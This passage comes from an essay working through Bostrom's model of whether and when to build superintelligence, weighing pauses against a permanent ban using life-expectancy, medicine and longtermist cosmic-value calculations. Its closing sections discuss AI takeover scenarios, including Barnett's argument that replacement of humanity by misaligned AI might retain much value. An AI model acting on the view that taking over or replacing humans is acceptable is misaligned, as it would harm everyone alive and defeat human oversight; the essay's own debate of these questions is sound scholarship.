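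In Bostrom's basic model, giving up superintelligence for good is best for people alive today only if the starting risk is above 97% and there is no safety progress. His table covers starting risks from 1% to 99%, and "never" appears only for a 99% risk that does not fall. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk is 44%, so "never" is also the answer for starting risks of 50%, 80% and 95%, again only without safety progress. If life after a success is twice as good, "never" is no longer the answer at 50%.

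With any steady progress, however slow, the model gives a launch date instead, but some of these dates are absurd. For a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, with 3% discounting, the best wait is 825 years. In the model, only about nine of today's eight billion people would still be alive by then. In reality none would be, so a presentist should treat any wait longer than a human lifetime as a permanent ban.

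The assumption that risk keeps falling towards zero is also doubtful. Researchers might reduce it from 90% to 60% and then get stuck, because the remaining problems are too hard or no test can show whether they are solved. Without discounting, building at 60% would still be much better than a ban. At a 3% discount rate with no improvement in quality of life, 60% is above break-even, and a permanent ban would be better than any pause. A presentist can therefore favour a permanent ban even if they think safety research makes some progress, provided they expect the risk to stay above break-even for as long as anyone now alive could benefit.

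### Pauses of 10, 50 and 100 years

Most people who worry about AI are less pessimistic than that, and for them the question is how much worse a permanent ban is than a long pause. This table uses the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no change in quality of life.

| Policy | Share still alive at launch | Risk at launch | Years of life per person | Years discounted at 3% |
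|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100% | 50% | 700 | 16.3 |
| 10-year pause | 78% | 17% | 909 | 23.2 |
| 50-year pause | 29% | 0.3% | 429 | 19.1 |
| 100-year pause | 8% | Almost none | 152 | 18.2 |
| Permanent ban | – | – | 40 | 18.2 |

The ten-year pause is best in both of the last two columns. With discounting, a permanent ban is better than building now, because the 50% risk is above the 44% break-even risk. Someone who compared only those two policies would choose the ban, even though the ten-year pause is better.

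Without discounting, a permanent ban looks far worse than a century-long pause, at 40 years against 152. But the whole difference comes from the 8% of people still alive when the pause ends, about 650 million people who would all be at least 100 years old. The model has this many survivors because it uses a constant death rate, so people do not age. In the model, Rosa, who is 60 and has early Alzheimer's disease, has the same chance of surviving the next year as a healthy child.

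Real death rates are low for most of life and then rise steeply. Unless medicine improves greatly in the meantime, the true figure for a 100-year pause is therefore close to 40 years, the same as for a ban. With discounting, the difference is about three weeks of life per person even if we accept the 8%. If a government had already committed to a century-long pause, people now alive would therefore lose almost nothing if it became permanent.

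The constant death rate has the opposite effect on shorter pauses, making them look worse than they are. The actual 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. At the model's rate of 2.5%, about 200 million people would die each year. If we put 0.8% into the formula for *t*\*, the best wait in the 50% example rises from 9.4 years to about 19. The right answer is probably between the two, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

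A 50-year pause also looks better if we model ageing realistically. Half of the people alive today are younger than about 31, and most of them could expect to reach their seventies. If 40% of today's population survived the pause instead of 29%, the pause would be worth nearly 600 years per person instead of 429. So a presentist has good reason to care whether a restriction lasts 10, 50 or 100 years, but very little reason to care what happens after that.

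### Would success bring rejuvenation?

All these figures assume that if superintelligence goes well, people stop ageing. Haggstrom strongly opposes Bostrom's conclusions but agrees that the prospects for radical life extension from an aligned superintelligence "do look excellent". Still, a system could be safe without delivering everything people hoped for, and biology might be harder than expected.

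Without discounting, the verdict holds even if a successful superintelligence is unlikely to stop ageing. If the chance that it does is 10%, and people otherwise have 60 years left, success gives them an average of 194 more years, and the break-even risk is still 79%. A 3% discount rate lowers the break-even risk to 19%, because it removes most of the value of very long lives.

Delays in treatment matter in a similar way. In the model, death rates fall on the day of the launch, but new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Bostrom himself expects medicine from systems just short of superintelligence to take time to reach people worldwide. If rejuvenation arrived 20 years after a successful launch, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 95% without discounting, but from 44% to 21% at a 3% discount rate.

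The treatments might also reach very few people. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000. This case is extreme, and competition or public health systems would probably spread the treatments further. But a presentist who counts everyone equally has to multiply the gain by the share of people who would receive it.

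### What failure would do

The other simplifying assumption is that failure kills everyone. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction. If a failure killed half of humanity and left the rest with their ordinary 40 years, the break-even risk would rise from 97% to 98.6%. With a 3% discount rate, it would rise from 44% to 61%.

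Survival could also be worse than death, as in the permanent servitude that one commenter feared. Another pointed out that medicine capable of curing every disease could also prolong suffering. Suppose that in one failure out of ten, people live for 1,400 years in misery as bad as a good life is good. The value of failure, *C*, is then −140 years, and the undiscounted break-even risk is 88%. If every failure ended this way, the break-even risk would be 49%, and if the misery were also ten times as bad, it would be 9%. The result depends heavily on how likely such failures are and how much worse than death they would be, and nobody has good estimates of either.

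Even if death is the worst result of failure, it is unclear how a government should act on a break-even risk of 97%. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter took this literally and imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In a presentist calculation, this launch is exactly equivalent to a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought almost everyone would find the certain killing horrific, and that the gamble was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

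Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks of up to 97%, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The model leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people, and the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the expected results were the same. A government that wants only to maximise life expectancy can rely on the 97% figure, but Bostrom is right to limit what it proves, because most governments also care about avoiding the worst outcomes and about who bears the risk.

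Finally, people are not guaranteed 40 more years under a ban. Wars, engineered pandemics and other disasters could kill them sooner, and a successful superintelligence might prevent some of these. Adding a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which superintelligence would remove, would raise the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate from 44% to 53%. Better medicine developed without superintelligence would lower the break-even risk.

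## Estimating what tool AI could add to the lives of people alive today

The 97% break-even risk assumes that people under a permanent ban would live another 40 years on average, as they can expect to now. But a ban on superintelligence could still let researchers use tool AI, and medicine would keep improving. If a successful superintelligence would give people 1,400 years, the break-even risk falls by one percentage point for every 14 years that better medicine adds to life under a ban.

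| Average years left under a ban | Break-even risk | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 3%, life twice as good after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 67% |
| 100 | 93% | 23% | 62% |
| 200 | 86% | 12% | 56% |
| 700 | 50% | 2% | 51% |
| 1,400 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Without discounting, tool AI would have to add centuries of life to change the break-even risk much. At a 3% discount rate, 20 extra years lower it by ten percentage points, because even 1,400 years are worth only 33 after discounting. If tool AI extended lives as much as superintelligence would, but life after a success were twice as good as life with tool AI, building superintelligence would still be worth a risk of up to 50%. Tool AI might also improve the quality of life, which would narrow that advantage.

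The years in the first column are averages over people and possible outcomes. A 10% chance of rejuvenating everyone therefore counts the same as a certainty of rejuvenating a tenth of the population. Either would raise the average to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years and lower the break-even risk to 87%. Later treatments help less because people die while they wait. With Bostrom's constant death rates, a treatment that reversed ageing for everyone would lower the break-even risk to 51% if it arrived in 30 years, but only to 69% if it arrived in 50.

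### Curing diseases, slowing ageing and reversing it

An adult's yearly chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If it is 0.1% at 30, it will be about 1.3% at 60 and 18% at 90. This is why curing a single disease adds little to life expectancy. Cancer causes up to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, but a cure would lower a person's risk of death only to what it was about three years earlier, and the rising risk from other diseases would soon bring it back up.

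The next table applies this rule to a 30-year-old and to Rosa, who is 60. It ignores her Alzheimer's disease.

| Treatment | Years left at 30 | Years left at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 19 |
| Prevents a quarter of deaths at every age | 49 | 22 |
| Prevents half of deaths at every age | 53 | 26 |
| Prevents nine in ten deaths at every age | 71 | 42 |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 76 | 28 |
| Slows ageing by 90% | 219 | 50 |
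| Stops ageing | 1,000 | 74 |
| Restores the body of a healthy 20-year-old | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Medicine that prevented nine deaths in ten would give the 30-year-old only 26 more years. Slowing ageing does more for the young than for the old, because it only slows the rise in a person's risk of death. Rosa's risk is already high, so halving the speed of ageing would give her only about eight more years. Even if she stopped ageing altogether, she would have 74 years left. Only reversing ageing would give older people anything like the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, so it matters a great deal whether tool AI could help to achieve that.

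### Rejuvenating cells

The closest anyone has come to reversing aging in humans is an experiment on three people's eyes. Shinya Yamanaka used four genes to return adult cells to an embryonic-like state, which earned him a Nobel Prize in 2012 (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). Doing this to a whole body would be disastrous because nerve cells would stop being nerve cells. Partial reprogramming is meant to make a cell work as it did when it was younger without changing its type.

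ER-100, a gene therapy from the American company Life Biosciences, delivers three of Yamanaka's four genes into the eye. The company left out the fourth because it promotes cell division. The patient switches the genes on by taking the antibiotic doxycycline daily for eight weeks. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes one injection, which a doctor in California gave in April 2026 to a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

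Life Biosciences' *Pipeline* reports 56-day results for the first three glaucoma patients. None had a serious adverse event. Two could detect fainter lights than before in parts of their field of vision, improving by more than 4 decibels at no less than 28% of the points tested.

This is weak evidence that the treatment restores sight. DeepTech's *返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) notes that the trial has no control group, and that scores on this test depend on how alert patients are and how familiar they are with it. The company has not published complete maps of the patients' vision or their results on an ordinary eye chart. No one knows yet whether the improvement will last now that the patients have stopped taking doxycycline. The trial will enrol up to 18 people, and follow-up will continue until 2032.

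Even if the trial succeeded completely, a treatment for ageing throughout the body would still be far off. ER-100 is meant to revive damaged nerve cells that are still alive, and it cannot replace dead ones. The eye is also small, enclosed and easy to inject, while most people die because something fails in the heart, blood vessels, lungs or brain. Life Biosciences has reported improvements in mice with liver disease, so the method may work in other organs, but a treatment for the whole body would have to reach most tissues without causing cancer. The trial makes it more plausible that scientists could reverse ageing without superintelligence, but it provides no evidence yet that anyone would live longer.

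### Drugs designed with AI

Tool AI has already helped to design new drugs. The best-tested example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The disease affects about 5 million people, who survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a statement from PUMCH, a hospital involved in the drug's trial.

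*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the drug's developers used one AI method to choose a protein to block and another to generate molecules to block it. They took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate, which they then tested for safety in 78 healthy volunteers. *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the developers on Springer Nature Communities, puts their average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate at 13 months, compared with two and a half to four years across the industry.

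Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the drug's first trial in patients. For 12 weeks, 71 people in China took one of three doses or a placebo. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. A gain is striking because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends life. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

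Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed rentosertib, announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a larger phase 3 trial, the stage at which companies normally seek the evidence they need for approval. Rentosertib had entered human trials by early 2022, so AI saved a year or two at the beginning, but more than four years of testing followed before phase 3 started.

Suppose rentosertib completely cured each of those 5 million patients and gave them another 15 years. That would add 75 million years of life, or about three and a half days per person when averaged over eight billion people. If tool AI produced a hundred drugs this good, they would add only about a year to average life expectancy. They would be worth developing because they save lives, but they would hardly affect the comparison with superintelligence.

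A drug that slowed ageing itself would matter much more, and rentosertib's developers think their drug might do this. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) bases this claim on six ageing clocks, which estimate how old a person's body is from the levels of various proteins. But these patients were seriously ill, so a drug that reduced scarring in their lungs might make their protein levels look younger without slowing ageing anywhere else.

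### Testing drugs against ageing

Some researchers are testing drugs against ageing itself. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent organ transplant rejection, reliably extends the lives of mice, and in 2025 Gkioni and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* that combining it with a cancer drug lengthened their median lifespan by about 30%. There is much less evidence in people. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 healthy people aged 50 to 85 completed 48 weeks on a placebo or one of two low doses of rapamycin. The drug did not reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, but women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain.

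A trial that measured survival would have to be far bigger. If 2% of older volunteers normally die each year and a drug prevents a fifth of these deaths, then with 1,500 people in each group, about 30 would die in the first year without the drug and 24 with it. That difference could easily arise by chance, and convincing evidence would take about six years to accumulate. The planners of the TAME trial, which would test the diabetes drug metformin against ageing, chose a similar design that would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. They also intended to count new cases of diseases such as cancer and dementia, because deaths alone would be too few. They then spent years looking for funding.

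Ageing clocks could shorten such trials to months if regulators trusted them. Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported in 2025 that omega-3 supplements slowed several clocks by about three months in a three-year trial of 777 older people in Switzerland. Nobody knows whether the people who took the supplements will live any longer. Researchers can find out whether a clock predicts a treatment's effects only by waiting to see how long the treated people live, which is the delay the clocks were meant to avoid.

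A treatment with a very large effect would be easier to test. If it made 80-year-olds visibly younger, a few dozen patients would be enough to show that it had an effect, though not that it would remain safe for decades.

### How much can medicine achieve this century?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, and suggested that this might double the human lifespan to 150. The average person, now in their early thirties, would then have about 120 years left. If lifespans doubled under a ban, the break-even risk would be 91% without discounting and about 20% with it.

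A ban probably would not allow this, however. Amodei's forecast depends on what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would run as millions of copies, working on its own for days or weeks. That is close to superintelligence and very far from tool AI. A ban that permitted it would leave much of the danger in place, so supporters of a ban cannot simply use Amodei's estimate.

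Olshansky and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, along with Hong Kong and the United States, and found that life expectancy was rising more slowly than before. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100. These countries have already prevented most early deaths, and the doubling of the death rate with age limits how much life further progress against the diseases of old age can add.

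Their conclusion applies unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. Amodei expects AI to do that, so the two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Past trends are good evidence about what more medical progress of the same kind would achieve, but not about whether a new kind of treatment will work.

If global life expectancy rose from 73 to Japan's level of about 84, the average person might have 51 years left instead of 40. The break-even risk would fall to 96%, or 38% with discounting. Raising life expectancy this much requires no new discoveries, only clinics, vaccines, clean air and safer roads where people lack them.

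A plausible guess is that people under a ban would live for 50 more years on average, with perhaps a one in ten chance that tool AI helps to reverse ageing for everyone within 30 years. Including that chance raises the average to about 113 years and gives a break-even risk of 92%, or 38% at a 3% discount rate. The one in ten figure is only a guess, but the chance of reversal accounts for more than half of the undiscounted total, so a presentist who does not discount should care more about it than about any likely progress on individual diseases.

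### Delays that superintelligence would also face

Several of these delays would remain even if AI were much more intelligent. If doctors need to follow patients for five years after treatment, testing will take at least five years. Factories also have to make the treatment, regulators have to approve it, health workers have to deliver it, and somebody has to pay for it. A gene therapy that a specialist injects into each eye would be much harder to supply to billions of people than a pill.

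Superintelligence would still have advantages over tool AI. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and a system that understood biology better could avoid many of those failures. It might also find treatments that human scientists with narrow tools would never think of, run factories more efficiently and persuade regulators with better evidence. Some of the remaining delay comes from policy, and a government could reduce it even under a ban on superintelligence by paying for more trials or allowing patients to take greater risks.

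Superintelligence is less valuable relative to a ban if reversing ageing would take time under both. Suppose superintelligence reversed ageing 20 years after a successful launch, and tool AI did so in 40 years. People would have 865 years on average after a successful launch and 540 under the ban, so the break-even risk would be 38%, or 14% with discounting. If tool AI never reversed ageing, these figures would be 95% and 21% respectively. The case for taking large risks therefore depends on superintelligence achieving something that people could not otherwise achieve in time.

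### If death rates fell before the launch

Because of these delays, Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates. Such systems could also make the world more dangerous, by helping people build biological weapons or by provoking a major war. If death rates changed suddenly around that time, he thinks they would be more likely to rise than to fall.

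This view is reasonable for the first few years, which are what matter for a brief pause, but a permanent ban would last much longer than any trial. Bostrom himself says that medical breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is decades away, as it always would be under a permanent ban.

He also accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait, even before anyone received it. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years now. That may be true of the young, but it is too optimistic about the old. Rosa's risk of death would rise more slowly but would not fall, and she would have less than a 50% chance of surviving the 50 years.

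Bostrom then modelled a more extreme case, in which the yearly death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 once superintelligence is ready but before it is launched. A successful launch would then add nothing more to people's lifespans. The following table gives the best pause lengths in his model if superintelligence is ready today, safety improves quickly at first and then slowly, and life after a successful launch is twice as good.

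| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk | 99% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 26.4 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years | 43.0 years |
| 1 in 20 | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |

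In the model, people who hardly ever die still risk everything by launching superintelligence after a few decades, because life would be twice as good afterwards and safety research never stops reducing the risk. If life were no better after a launch, they would gain nothing from it and a permanent ban would be the best policy. Bostrom similarly says that launching could still be right in a world where people stopped dying altogether, but only with a significant improvement in quality of life, some discounting and continued progress on safety.

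Longer lives under a ban would also give a presentist a reason to care whether a 100-year pause becomes permanent, which hardly matters with ordinary lifespans. Suppose tool AI gave people 200 more years on average, and AI risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year. The best pause would lengthen from 9.4 years to about 24, reducing the risk at launch from 19% to 4%. But about 60% of people would survive even a 100-year pause, and such a pause would be worth 928 years per person, compared with 200 under a permanent ban. Longer lives would make it easier to wait for superintelligence, but they would also make giving it up for good a bigger loss, unless tool AI could provide nearly everything that superintelligence would.

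### Cryonics

Cryonics companies offer another way to wait. They cool people's bodies or brains to very low temperatures soon after legal death, hoping that later technology can revive them. Nobody has revived a person or any other mammal this way. The most encouraging evidence comes from single organs. In 2023, University of Minnesota researchers transplanted rat kidneys that they had stored at very low temperatures for up to 100 days, and the kidneys worked.

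If everyone who died under a ban had a 5% chance of being revived and living another 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by 70 years and the break-even risk would fall to 92%. Only a few thousand people have signed up for cryonic preservation, so its effect on the world average is practically zero. A government could pay for preservation on a large scale, but this would suit a pause better than a permanent ban. Repairing a frozen brain may require superintelligence, in which case a permanent ban would also rule out revival.

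## Calculating the longtermist verdict

If civilization spreads through space, so many people could live in the future that a longtermist's total would hardly depend on those alive today. Bostrom argued in 2003 that longtermists should put reducing existential risk ahead of settling space sooner. Many longtermists use this argument to defend slowing AI down, even though delaying superintelligence could also delay settling space, but the argument does not extend to a permanent ban.

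### The cost of delay

Bostrom first estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If they each lived for a century, or about 3 billion seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than 10¹³ potential lives.

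Bostrom's higher estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations. The energy of one star could power about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. Dividing 10³⁸ by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Even on the lower estimate, a one-day delay loses about 10¹⁸ potential lives, while about 170,000 actual people die in a day. The comparison assumes that welfare adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life is worth the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would still hold if we relaxed both assumptions somewhat.

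These numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important, but a catastrophe would cost even more. Suppose civilization could flourish for *T* years and each year is worth *v*. A delay of *d* years costs *dv*. A catastrophe costs the whole future, *Tv*, so lowering its probability by *x* is worth *xTv* on average. The delay is worthwhile if

*d* < *xT*.

The value of a year, *v*, has dropped out, so the result is the same whether a second of delay loses 10¹³ lives or 10²⁹. It depends on how long the future could be. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only 1 billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years. A longer future would justify a longer delay, which is why Bostrom says that a single percentage point is worth more than 10 million years.

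The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated another loss from delay. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, in a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because a sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, the volume shrinks each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

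That is a loss of about three galaxies a year, but losing 1% of them would take 50 million years, and losing about 20% would take a billion. Slower spacecraft would reach far fewer galaxies, but the percentage lost each year would be about the same. Ord had already argued in *The precipice* (2020) that this relative loss is what matters, and that it is too slow to justify a "grand strategy of haste". If receding galaxies are the only loss from waiting, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years, and a 150-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 3 in 100 million.

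### How long a longtermist would wait

In Bostrom's model for people alive today, the best wait was 9.4 years if the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year. A longtermist who lost only one part in 5 billion by waiting another year would wait 184 years, until the risk was about 1 in 500 million.

If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction until launch, as in the earlier example, the best wait falls to 38 years. So in practice, the length of a longtermist's pause depends much more on risks such as pandemics and nuclear war than on receding galaxies.

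Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar answer in a discussion that Matthew Barnett started in 2023 with *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) Greenblatt thought longtermists should wait until another year's delay would lower the risk by only 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points. By then, delay would add about as much danger from other sources as it removed. In the example, that means waiting 38 to 60 years. Barnett would go ahead at a much higher risk, perhaps around 10% in total, although he thought the total mattered less than how much further delay would reduce it.

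### Why a permanent ban is different

A permanent ban uses up all the time available, so its cost is everything that humanity could have achieved only with superintelligence.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes this kind of loss in its classification of existential catastrophes. Besides human extinction, it lists permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, defined as economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The other two categories are civilizations that reach maturity but use it very badly, and civilizations that start well but are later ruined.

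One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A ban on superintelligence would be narrower, since people could go on improving rockets, medicine and tool AI. But his examples of what a mature civilization could do include building superintelligent minds and settling space on a large scale with self-replicating probes. Whether a ban would be an existential catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether people could settle space on that scale without superintelligence.

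Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. If a permanent ban on superintelligence counts as an existential catastrophe, it has no chance of an OK outcome, so the rule favours building superintelligence even at a 99% risk of catastrophe. If the ban counts as OK and would certainly hold, the rule favours the ban over building at even a 1% risk. A small change in how much loss counts as "drastic" therefore reverses the verdict.

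Bostrom did not mean maxipok as an absolute principle, and he noted that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Someone could therefore accept that a permanent ban is an existential catastrophe and still support it. To decide, we need to know how much of the future's value each outcome would preserve.

### The longtermist break-even risk

Let *S* again be the value of the future if superintelligence goes well. For the longtermist calculation, let *B* be the value of the future under a permanent ban and *A* the value of a future run by misaligned AI. These replace *N* and *C* in the earlier formula, so the break-even risk is

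*p*\* = (*S* − *B*) / (*S* − *A*).

If misaligned AI leaves nothing of value, *A* is zero and the break-even risk depends only on *B*, the share of the value of success that a ban would preserve. The break-even risk is 99% if *B* is 1%, 50% if *B* is 50%, and 1% if *B* is 99%. *B* depends mainly on how far a civilization without superintelligence could spread.

A longtermist can therefore want a much longer pause than a presentist and still accept a higher risk to avoid a permanent ban. The presentist's break-even risk was 97%, or 44% at a 3% discount rate. A longtermist who thinks a ban would preserve only 1% of the future's value would accept a risk of up to 99% if the only alternative were never to build. The next table again uses a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with *A* at zero. The last column adds the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes until launch.

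| Policy | AI risk at launch | Value as a share of *S* | Value with other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10-year pause | 17% | 83% | 82% |
| 50-year pause | 0.3% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 100-year pause | Almost none | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000-year pause | Almost none | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| Permanent ban | – | *B* | *B* |

If *B* is 1%, building now and all the pauses are far better than the ban. If *B* is 99% even with the other dangers, the ban is the best option in the last column. Presentists with a 3% discount rate would rank the ten-year pause first, then the ban, then building now. Longtermists who think *B* is 1% would agree that a pause is best but would put the ban last.

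A permanent ban is better than every pause only if the risk would stay too high forever. Leaving other dangers aside, a ban that would preserve half the value of success is best only if safety research can never get the risk below 50%. If a ban would preserve 99% of that value, it is best unless researchers can get the risk below 1%, and many people who expect safety research to make good progress would still doubt that it could get the risk that low.

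The low value of a ban also makes it more dangerous to begin a pause that might never end. Suppose *B* is 1% and a ten-year pause would lower the risk from 50% to 17%. The pause is worth trying unless it has more than about a 40% chance of becoming permanent. But if the risk is already down to 2%, another ten years would lower it only to 0.7%, and a 1.4% chance of the pause becoming permanent would make extending it a mistake. Longtermists who rightly support an initial pause may therefore have good reason to oppose extending it.

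### Would a future run by AI be worthless?

So far *A* has been zero, as it would be if an asteroid destroyed all complex life. A misaligned superintelligence might kill or disempower everyone and then settle the galaxies itself. If its descendants had good lives, a longtermist who counts welfare equally wherever it occurs would have to count theirs.

In 2025, Barnett, an AI researcher, developed this into an objection to the usual longtermist case for delay. He agreed that being killed by AI would be terrible for people alive today. But every generation dies and another takes over, and he argued that replacement by AI might be more like this than like the end of all life. Anyone who regards such a replacement as the loss of nearly all future value must therefore show that the AIs' lives would be much worse than human ones, or admit to valuing the human species for its own sake. In the 2023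 discussion, Barnett said he might identify more with an AI trained to behave like him than with the human species.

Barnett allowed that a utilitarian could favour delay if misaligned AIs would be unconscious or would create great suffering, but he complained that people rarely gave evidence for either. In his earlier essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he concluded that work on aligning AI was not obviously beneficial by total utilitarian standards, though the case would change considerably if it made future minds more likely to be conscious.

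In Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, "humanity" means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the definition does not favour the human species as such. He thinks people might change into something very different without anything having gone wrong. But he counts it as a catastrophe if machines replace people and have no experiences, or have far worse lives than they could have had. Whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe therefore depends on what the AIs would be like.

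Greenblatt answered Barnett on the same terms. He said he would be reasonably happy to hand the universe over to aliens, or to dogs with human-level intelligence. He estimated that a future under alien control would be 50% to 90% as valuable as one under human control, but that a future under AIs that had taken over would be only 10% to 30% as valuable. He would think better of AIs that could have taken over and chose not to, because seizing control reveals something about a system's character. He also thought that human extinction would not be much worse than a complete takeover that left people alive, because what matters most is how the AIs would use the resources of space.

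A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggested a reason human control might be worth so much more, even if most people aren't altruists. Suppose a tenth of all resources belong to people who, after careful reflection, want to do as much good as possible, while everyone else mainly wants status. The altruists could buy computing power from the others and use it to run very good lives. The same resources might produce much less welfare if they were used to run minds that exist only because they are useful workers. We know that some humans would try to use space to create very good lives, but we don't know that a misaligned AI would.

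Barnett thought our ignorance was no reason to prefer delay, because an AI civilization might also turn out better than ours. His critics replied that later generations of humans will share many of our values, while AIs that had taken over probably would not. He answered that AIs will learn from human data. Nobody can settle this now, but a longtermist loses very little by waiting to find out more. If the expected value of *A* is even slightly below that of *S*, a delay of millions of years can be worthwhile if it makes AI safer.

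The objection matters more for a permanent ban, because judging a ban means comparing *A* with *B* as well as with *S*. This table gives break-even risks, with *A* and *B* expressed as shares of *S*.

| Value under a ban (*B*) | *A* = −100% | *A* = 0 | *A* = 10% | *A* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | Any risk | Any risk |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

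"Any risk" means that building is better than a ban even if misaligned AI is certain to take over. Greenblatt's estimate of 10% to 30% gives this result if a ban would preserve only 1% of the value of success, even though he was arguing against Barnett. Most people would find it monstrous to choose certain death for everyone alive because the AIs might use the galaxies well. But that choice follows if all welfare counts equally and these estimates are right, so anyone who rejects it has to weigh welfare differently or revise the estimates.

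Barnett's own estimates show that he does not reason as a pure longtermist. In the same discussion, he valued aligned AI at 100% if built immediately and 50% if built in a century, and misaligned AI at 15% and 25% respectively, though he said he had not thought much about the exact numbers. On Ord's figures, a century of delay reduces value by 0.000002%. Barnett's estimate for aligned AI falls by half because he cares about people who exist now and about their communities and values, much of which will be gone in a century.

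The first column of the table covers the case in which failure would be as bad as success would be good. If misaligned AI filled space with suffering, for example, a ban that preserved only 1% of the value of success would be better than building at any risk above 50%. A longtermist has as much reason to investigate that possibility as the possibility that AIs might flourish.

### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that we can judge how a decision made now will affect the very distant future. Critics say we are clueless about this. Someone in the year 1000 could hardly have known how to benefit people today, and a million years is about a thousand times as long.

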